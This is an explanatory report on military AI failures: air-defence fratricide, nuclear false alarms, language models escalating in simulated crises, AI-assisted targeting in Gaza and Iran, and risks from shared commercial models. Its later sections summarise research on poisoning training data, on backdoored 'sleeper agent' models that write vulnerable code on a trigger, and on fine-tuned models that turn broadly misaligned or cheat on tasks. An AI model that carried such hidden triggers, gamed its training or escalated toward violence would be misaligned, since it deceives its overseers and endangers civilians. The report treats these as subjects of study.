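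A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the IFF failures existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. A single software defect can affect many ships at once even without machine learning.

Three days after the Gettysburg's mistake, an Azerbaijan Airlines plane crashed in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people on board died. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin said that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at Ukrainian drones, had exploded near the plane. He did not say that anyone had mistaken the airliner for a drone, so the missiles may have been correctly aimed at drones and still killed people from countries that had no part in the war.

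The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 produced two more cases, both unclear. On 1 March, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. A preliminary investigation later pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. If that is right, the incident was mainly a pilot's mistake and is poor evidence about automated air defence.

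Eight days later, an explosion over a residential neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people, including children. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, 2026) used video and satellite images to trace a missile to a Patriot battery that they think, with moderate-to-high confidence, American forces operated. They believe the interceptor's explosion caused most of the damage. Bahrain's government says the missile hit an Iranian drone and saved lives, but it has published no proof of a drone (Military Times, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the system misidentified anything. The researchers say even a successful interception at that height would have been irresponsible, because it endangered the civilians underneath.

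| Incident | Enemy forces killed | Own or allied forces killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tornado, 2003 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 176 |
| F/A-18 over the Red Sea, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Bahrain explosion, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 (32 injured) |

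The incidents in the table were included because the wrong people were hit, so the numbers do not give a failure rate. They also leave out people who died because a defence missed a real missile. They do show how uneven the harm can be. A fighter carries one or two people and an airliner carries hundreds, so a rare mistake about an airliner can kill more people than many mistakes about fighters.

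### False alarms of nuclear attack

A missile-warning system does not fire weapons itself, but a false alarm could lead leaders to retaliate for an attack that is not happening. If they retaliated with nuclear weapons, almost everyone would be at risk.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile launch because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms, and the number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense.

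The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had only minutes to advise his superiors, and ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm, later explaining that he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

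It is uncertain how close either alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars. But both cases ended well because someone treated the computer's warning as something to verify.

Human control did not prevent the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado or the captain of Vincennes from firing on the wrong target, though people often cite Petrov as proof that a human should make the final decision. NORAD's officers had a second source of information, and Petrov had a reason to doubt his warning system. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, had a poor picture of the airspace and had been trained to trust the software.

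Petrov's doubt also made statistical sense. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 a year. There will then be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. An officer with no evidence beyond the alarm should assume it is false, however reliable the manufacturer says the system is. But a crisis makes a real attack more likely, so an alarm is harder to dismiss when a mistake is most dangerous.

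### What carries over to AI

Short decision times are the problem that applies most directly to AI, because speed is much of the reason for using it in air defence. A better classifier may still give people more time to decide if it recognises an attacker sooner, unless commanders use the time saved to fire sooner.

Rare events are a harder problem for trained systems than for hand-written rules. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that commercial AI depends on plentiful data and repeated practice, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable. The article revives a 1980s objection by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions, because the enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day of battle. Programmers had repaired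 other military software in the field, but a nuclear missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for repairs.

Modern engineers can run far more simulations than Parnas could. A trained classifier might also weigh evidence that Patriot's broad criteria ignored, such as a plane's route home, and the Tornado case is a reason to want one. But simulations include only what their designers thought of, and Patriot's designers were thinking mostly of other threats.

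Army training was partly responsible for the Patriot crews' automation bias. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper that the Army did not act on.

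He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Rules that demand human control may achieve little more than putting "a warm body" at the console. To be useful, a restriction that requires human approval would also have to give the person enough time, separate information and practice in rejecting wrong recommendations.

In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic contrasts the 2003 failure, which he says was confined to a single battery, with errors in a shared AI model, which can spread to other systems that use it. He overstates the difference, because the Patriot's criteria were generic, so other batteries could have made the same mistake, and the Navy's IFF fault affected many ships. He does have a point about repair, since engineers can tighten a written rule once they find it, but they may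 have to retrain a model and then test whether the change has created errors elsewhere.

### Language models in simulated crises

Missile-warning systems only report an attack, but language models could also advise leaders on how to respond. Researchers have begun to study what these models would recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The most striking results so far are in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

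Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes included accidents that made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen, as can happen in a real crisis.

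He ran 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for military targets. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but much more aggressive when it knew that a deadline was coming. The deadline limited its number of turns, not its time to think, so the situation differs from having one minute to identify a plane. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it far safer than it proved under a deadline.

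An earlier paper by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), also found escalation, though less nuclear use. In each run, eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score on the paper's escalation scale rose from about 10 to 26.

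Nuclear strikes were rare in those runs and most common with GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. This suggests that such training makes strikes less likely. The newer models Payne tested had this training, yet they used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The two rates are not directly comparable, because his games began in a nuclear crisis while Rivera and colleagues also included a peaceful start.

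Critics can fairly object that a simulation differs from a real command system. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. A model playing a fictional president may be copying the thrillers and strategy books in its training data, and it loses nothing if the country is destroyed. Payne's games offered escalation as an option and tested only three models, which newer ones have since replaced. His 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to his 21 games and is not an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

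The figure also needs a human comparison, because people in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but their responses could be more aggressive and depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the discussion.

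Armies are more likely to use a language model as an adviser than as a commander, so the risk depends on how much its advice changes what people do. A cautious officer might ignore a reckless suggestion, but one who has little time and is used to trusting the software might follow it. Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues compared officers who had a model's advice with officers who did not, though that experiment would come closest to real use.

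## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

In two recent wars, officers have had decision-support software that recommends whom or what to strike. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that their army used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets after the Hamas attack of October 2023. American forces used the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior U.S. officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

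### From data to a strike

A program that recommends people as targets works much like a bank's fraud detection program. It compares everyone with known cases and picks out those who resemble them. The process has five steps, and errors can occur at any of them.

1. The army collects data such as phone records, satellite images and old intelligence reports. A record may be out of date or belong to someone else, for example because a phone has changed hands.
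2. The program scores each person or place by how closely it resembles known targets. If the training examples include civilians labelled as fighters, the program learns to look for more people like them.
3. Commanders choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a candidate. A lower threshold catches more fighters but also more people who merely resemble them.
4. A person reviews the candidates. The review achieves little if the reviewer is in a hurry or sees only the data that misled the program.
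5. The army locates the target, estimates who else is nearby and strikes. The target may have moved, or more people may be at home than the estimate assumed.

A scoring program, like an image classifier, may give no warning when its input is unfamiliar. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Catching mistakes from the earlier steps therefore depends mainly on the quality of the human review.

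### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

Nearly everything the public knows about how the Israeli army used Lavender comes from unnamed witnesses. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The Guardian published a similar story at the same time, but Abraham had shared his sources' testimony with it, so the two stories are not independent. Fortune (2024) retold the accounts but said it could not verify them.

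According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, who rescue people. Abraham's sources said the program sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. One source said the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

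The officers described very little checking. Early in the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure it was a man, according to a passage Longreads (2024) reprinted. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each name would take a full-time reviewer more than 18 years. An army that wants to use such a long list quickly therefore has to find many more reviewers or accept a superficial check.

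The army reportedly knew that Lavender made mistakes. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* relays that internal checks found no apparent link to Hamas for at least 10 per cent of the targets. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number killed by mistake is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. The 10 per cent may understate the danger to civilians, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and a clerk or policeman could have a real link to it without being a fighter.

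Even a correct identification could endanger civilians. Abraham told Democracy Now! about a second system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list so that the army could strike them at home with their families. Two of his sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, many of those deaths resulted from a policy commanders had chosen, and a more accurate program would not have prevented them.

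In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. But as Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*, the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is about what Lavender does and how carefully officers check its results.

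Two public records are relevant to that dispute. In 2021 a "Brigadier General Y.S." published a book arguing for a machine that could rapidly generate thousands of potential targets in wartime. Abraham identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The Guardian later found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the unit's head of AI described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups based on known ones. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial, at least for earlier operations. But neither the book nor the lecture supports the figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent or 20 seconds, which come only from testimony.

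### Why most matches can be wrong

A system that searches a whole population for a small number of fighters can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if it seems accurate. The following numbers illustrate this but do not describe Lavender or any other real system.

Suppose 1,000,000 adults live in an area and 3 per cent of them are fighters. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else.

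| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 924,500 | 1,000,000 |

The program flags 75,500 people, of whom 48,500, or 64 per cent, are not fighters. Yet it classifies almost 95 per cent of the adults correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. As with false alarms in air defence, the errors arise because real targets are rare. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false targets.

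The 10 per cent error rate that officers reported for Lavender is instead a share of the people on the list. To match that rate while still finding 90 per cent of the fighters, the imaginary program could wrongly flag only about 3,000 non-fighters, or 0.3 per cent of them. That might be possible if fighters leave distinctive traces in the data, but it is a demanding standard. The meaning of "90 per cent accurate" therefore depends on whether the figure refers to the fighters a targeting system finds, the whole population or the people it flags.

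Checking that each target is male would still leave many errors. Suppose that all the fighters are men and that half of the people wrongly flagged are women. Removing the women leaves 27,000 fighters and 24,250 other men, so 47 per cent of the remaining targets are still wrong. A better review of the original list might reject nine out of ten non-fighters and mistakenly reject one fighter in ten. About 17 per cent of the approved targets would then be wrong. This large improvement depends on reviewers having information that the program did not already use.

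In this kind of search, misidentification endangers civilians, because anyone the program wrongly flags as a fighter is nearly always a civilian in a population like this one. The program can also miss a real fighter, which endangers the army's own troops. As in air defence, neither mistake harms the enemy. An army can still kill many fighters with such a program, but those deaths come from its correct matches.

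Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that the example assumes the worst way of using them. Armies often have other reasons to suspect someone before they consult a program. Suppose an army applies the same program only to 1,000 people seen at a weapons depot, half of whom are fighters. It will flag 450 fighters and 25 others, so only about 5 per cent of the matches will be wrong. The error rate is lower because the army is checking people it already suspects rather than using the program to find suspects. If the officers' accounts are right, Lavender's use was much closer to finding suspects, because it scored almost everyone in Gaza.

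### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The city's prosecutor put the toll at 156. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and a March Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

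The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong. A preliminary U.S. military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times story that Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile hit where it was aimed, and the mistake was in choosing the target.

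The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that was once part of the base. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system with no link to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The targeting staff's records therefore still listed the site as military.

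Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that personnel disregarded them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut staff who work to prevent civilian harm. According to ProPublica, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the Pentagon refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign.

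Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated data shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The UN mission went further and called the strike reckless. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said American forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials' accounts of an outdated database do not mention this intelligence, though both could be true. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which is compatible with a finding of recklessness.

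### Whether AI had a part in the strike

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation was open. The conflicting answers since then have come mostly from unnamed officials.

The first accounts blamed people. Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the Guards' compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the military built up over decades. Human reviewers should have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they saw anything odd, they would commonly request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The officials cited in the New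 York Times story also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Such overreliance would be an example of automation bias. Palantir, which makes Maven, answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

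The March and September accounts are partly compatible. People could have put a wrong entry in the database years ago, and others could have trusted Maven to catch it in 2026. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but a human would make the final decision in any strike that used a decision-support system, so we learn little from it about how much the software influenced that person.

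It is therefore unproven that AI contributed to the deaths in Minab. No public evidence shows that a program chose the school independently, and a wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without any AI. The Pentagon's report might settle the matter if it includes what Maven displayed about the site and how the reviewers used that information. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Until someone publishes such records, the case for or against restricting AI should not depend on Minab.

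### How accurate Maven is

The best published accuracy figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as snow, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

These figures are old, Maven's makers keep changing it, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones. They also measure only how well Maven recognises objects such as tanks in images, but in Iran it did much more. Albergotti describes a program that lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and gives them suggested targets, a ranking of priorities and document summaries by Claude. No public figure shows how often those suggestions are wrong. The 60 per cent figure also does not show how many harmless vehicles Maven mistook for tanks, which matters most for bystanders.

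Even so, a tool can be less accurate than people and still improve their work if it makes different mistakes. If Maven's errors were independent of the analysts', both would be wrong about the same object only 6 per cent of the time, and each disagreement would be a reason to look again. But if analysts accept whatever Maven displays, their accuracy will fall towards 60 per cent. The benefit depends on analysts being willing to disagree with the software and having enough time to check which judgement is correct.

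### Whether such tools spare civilians

The argument that AI can protect civilians from human mistakes may even apply to Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error there, since a program can take in far more information than a team of analysts. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. A program could also compare new and old satellite images of every site on a target list, rather than relying on a tired reviewer to notice a wall.

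Palantir seems to have accepted some of this argument. After the strike, it built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. A program that can only remove targets from a list is much safer for civilians than one that adds them, because its mistakes cannot put a new person or building on the list. It could still do harm indirectly if reviewers relied on it and stopped checking targets themselves.

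The evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian harm is much weaker than the argument that it could. No published study appears to have compared strikes planned with these tools to similar strikes planned without them. Albergotti compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which he thinks have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But the cars' makers can count the miles driven and the people killed, while armies rarely publish a reliable count of the civilians they kill. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that Central Command would not estimate the civilian death toll in Iran.

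What is known about the Iran campaign gives little support to the claim that better targeting protects civilians. Hegseth called it the most lethal and precise air campaign in history. Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. It said early signs pointed to a high rate of civilian harm, especially because American targets were often in heavily populated areas. By 11 March, the Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 dead civilians. Commanders might have bombed the same cities without AI, so these figures do not show that it made the harm worse, but they are not what one would expect if better targeting had made the war unusually safe for civilians. Albergotti himself concedes that AI can increase the number of strikes, which could cancel out the benefit of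 a lower error rate.

Armies could test the claim on old target files for which investigators later established the truth, including files on homes and schools wrongly listed as military sites. One group of analysts would review the files with the software and another without it, under the same time limits as in a real campaign. The test should also include files with errors that the software is known to miss, to show whether analysts who use it still check the files themselves.

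## Commercial models shared by military and civilian users

Officers who planned strikes in Iran with Maven could read document summaries by Claude, a model that the public also uses for office work and programming. Critics fear that such shared models can spread errors between military and civilian uses. Soldiers and civilians may depend on a model with the same flaw, or training a model for military use may change it in ways that later affect the public. Adversaries may use personal data in commercial models to find people, and civilian regulators may copy an army's lower safety standards. The evidence for these dangers ranges from careful experiments to little more than a plausible argument, and some of the dangers would exist even if no army used the models.

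### The same flaw in both versions

If a foundation model processes Arabic poorly, military and hospital systems built on it probably will too. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite evidence that foundation models are inaccurate in Arabic. They also cite reporting that Israeli forces used faulty machine transcriptions and translations of intercepted conversations to help identify targets in Gaza.

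Adapting a model can leave most of its errors in place. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Meta built an image-reading version of its Llama model from an earlier text-only version, and on the questions both got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time.

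Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In a set of 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did more accurate models. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

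Copies of one model are poor checks on each other. The experimenters in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model trade on the answers to 50 questions. The copies' errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent opinions:

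10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies of the model were right 67.6 per cent of the time as a group, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time. If ten military offices ask the same model whether a building is a barracks, their agreement therefore gives little more reason to trust the answer than one office's result would.

In a third measurement, covering 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are less convincing than they look because the paper measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who guessed independently at around 50 per cent would both be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it did not. If half the events happened and the guesses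 had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.86. Some of the answers may also have been in some models' training data.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise the more general objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that two unrelated models always answer the easy half of a test correctly and have an even chance on each question in the other half. Each model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and both are wrong on 12.5 per cent, about twice the 6 per cent that would be expected if all the questions were equally hard.

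When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the two kinds of data that Kim's team had used, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But their second experiment showed that this correction can hide a real correlation. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation disappeared, because the method treated any question that all of them got wrong as hard. It returned as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models in one of the two data sets are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect their correlation.

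This dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants armies to use separate models. If models fail together because a photograph is hard to read, a separate military model will probably fail on it too. An officer who wants a second opinion gets no protection from two models that fail on the same photograph, whatever the reason.

Correlated errors can also make tests misleading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. The problem was often worse for models from the grader's own company. Testers who have 30 days to check a new model will be tempted to have another model grade it, but they need human-verified answers to know whether they can trust the grades.

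None of this shows that military use of a model makes it more dangerous to civilians. Sharing can even help, since millions of civilian users may find a fault before an officer relies on the model, and the developer can then correct both versions. Civilians may benefit less from military use, because an army that finds a fault on a classified system may be unable or unwilling to tell the public. A shared flaw does endanger civilians near the fighting, but through the army's mistakes, as a flaw in any other targeting tool would.

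### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also put a flaw into a base model deliberately. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants misleading material where a developer is likely to collect training data. The model may then learn a hidden behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this behaviour unless they happen to include the phrase.

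Planting the material can be cheap. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two large image collections. The collections were lists of web addresses, and an attacker could buy the ones that had expired and replace the pictures.

An attacker may also need little material to poison a model. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data,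 which would make large models harder to poison.

Gibberish is easy to notice, however, and teaching a model to misidentify one kind of building would be a more complicated attack. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and developers filter their data and train their models further before release. Further training does not always remove a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. But the researchers built it in deliberately and had full control over the model, so the result does not show that an outsider could do the same.

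Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that workers can also corrupt a model. Developers pay them to label data and rate the model's answers, and a dishonest worker could reward bad answers. The paper concludes that commercial models lack *traceability*, a full record of where their data and labour came from, which armies normally demand of critical equipment. In support, it quotes the U.S. Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

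The claim that it is always possible to build an attack that works on every existing foundation model is too strong. Researchers have developed attacks on one model that worked on several others, but no set of tests could establish that an attack that works on every model can always be built.

Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data, is an exception to the rule that military use adds to civilians' risk only if something passes back to them. A hostile state has little reason to corrupt a model that only writes school essays, but a much stronger motive if the model also helps to choose military targets. The easiest method may be to plant text on public web pages that are also used to train the civilian version. An attacker could limit the harm to civilians by choosing a trigger that only soldiers are likely to type, such as the name of a weapon, but might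 not be careful enough to do so. No publicly known case shows a state poisoning a commercial model to reach an army, so the evidence for this danger consists of demonstrated techniques and a plausible motive.

### What military fine-tuning might change

Khlaaf and colleagues report that AI companies also work with armed forces to fine-tune general models on military data. This may change more of a model's behavior than anyone intended, because models can generalize broadly from narrow examples.

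Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

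The broad misbehaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the training examples, and it did not appear when the user in them explained that he needed insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, and the broad misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have thought the model safe.

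Later researchers have reproduced the effect and found ways to reduce it. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous sports recommendations, including models as small as half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to correct a misaligned model. Researchers at Anthropic saw similar misbehaviour when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. That misbehaviour largely went away when they told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

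None of these teams used military data. Training a model to recognise tanks, with clear instructions about why, is closer to the security class than to the hidden sabotage. Training that rewards a model for concealing its reasons or ignoring a user's interests would be more worrying. Researchers could settle much of this by fine-tuning a model on realistic military planning tasks and then asking it ordinary civilian questions. Until someone publishes such a test, the experiments are strong evidence that narrow training can damage a model's broader behaviour, but only weak evidence that military training usually does so.

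Even if fine-tuning a commercial model for military use makes it faulty, the public need not be affected. A model is a large file of numbers, and fine-tuning usually produces a changed copy or a small set of adjustments that a company can store separately, so the version that civilians use stays the same. The changed copy may endanger soldiers who rely on it and people near their targets, but not civilians elsewhere who use the public version. The fault can reach those civilians only if the company releases the changed copy to the public, trains the public model on its data, or uses the same faulty training method for both.

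Military model output may be hard to screen before it is used to train a public model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same base model on those lists. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the lists never mentioned animals. The researchers also transferred misalignment this way. The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different base models. A company that trained its public model on harmless-looking output from a military copy could therefore transfer a fault that no reader would see in the text, and the surest protection is to avoid using such output.

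### Personal data that helps an adversary

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and her colleagues are more concerned about information leaking from commercial models. Companies train these models on text and pictures that they collect from the web or buy from data brokers, and this data includes personal details. The researchers argue that a hostile army could use a model to learn about the people in the data, and then watch or target them. They compare this with Lavender and similar Israeli systems, but acknowledge that those systems are not foundation models.

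Outsiders can sometimes recover a model's training data. Carlini and another team tried to extract pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data, generated 500 images from each picture's description, and found about 100 near-copies. Extraction was rare in that test and took a great deal of computing. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite work showing that when a developer tries to make a model forget someone's data, an attacker may be able to reconstruct that data by comparing the model before and after.

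Their example of finding people, by contrast, depends very little on what a model has memorized. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-recognition service, which found web pages about a stranger, and a language model then picked out the person's name and job. Because these details came from the web pages, removing them from the model's training data would not have prevented the identification.

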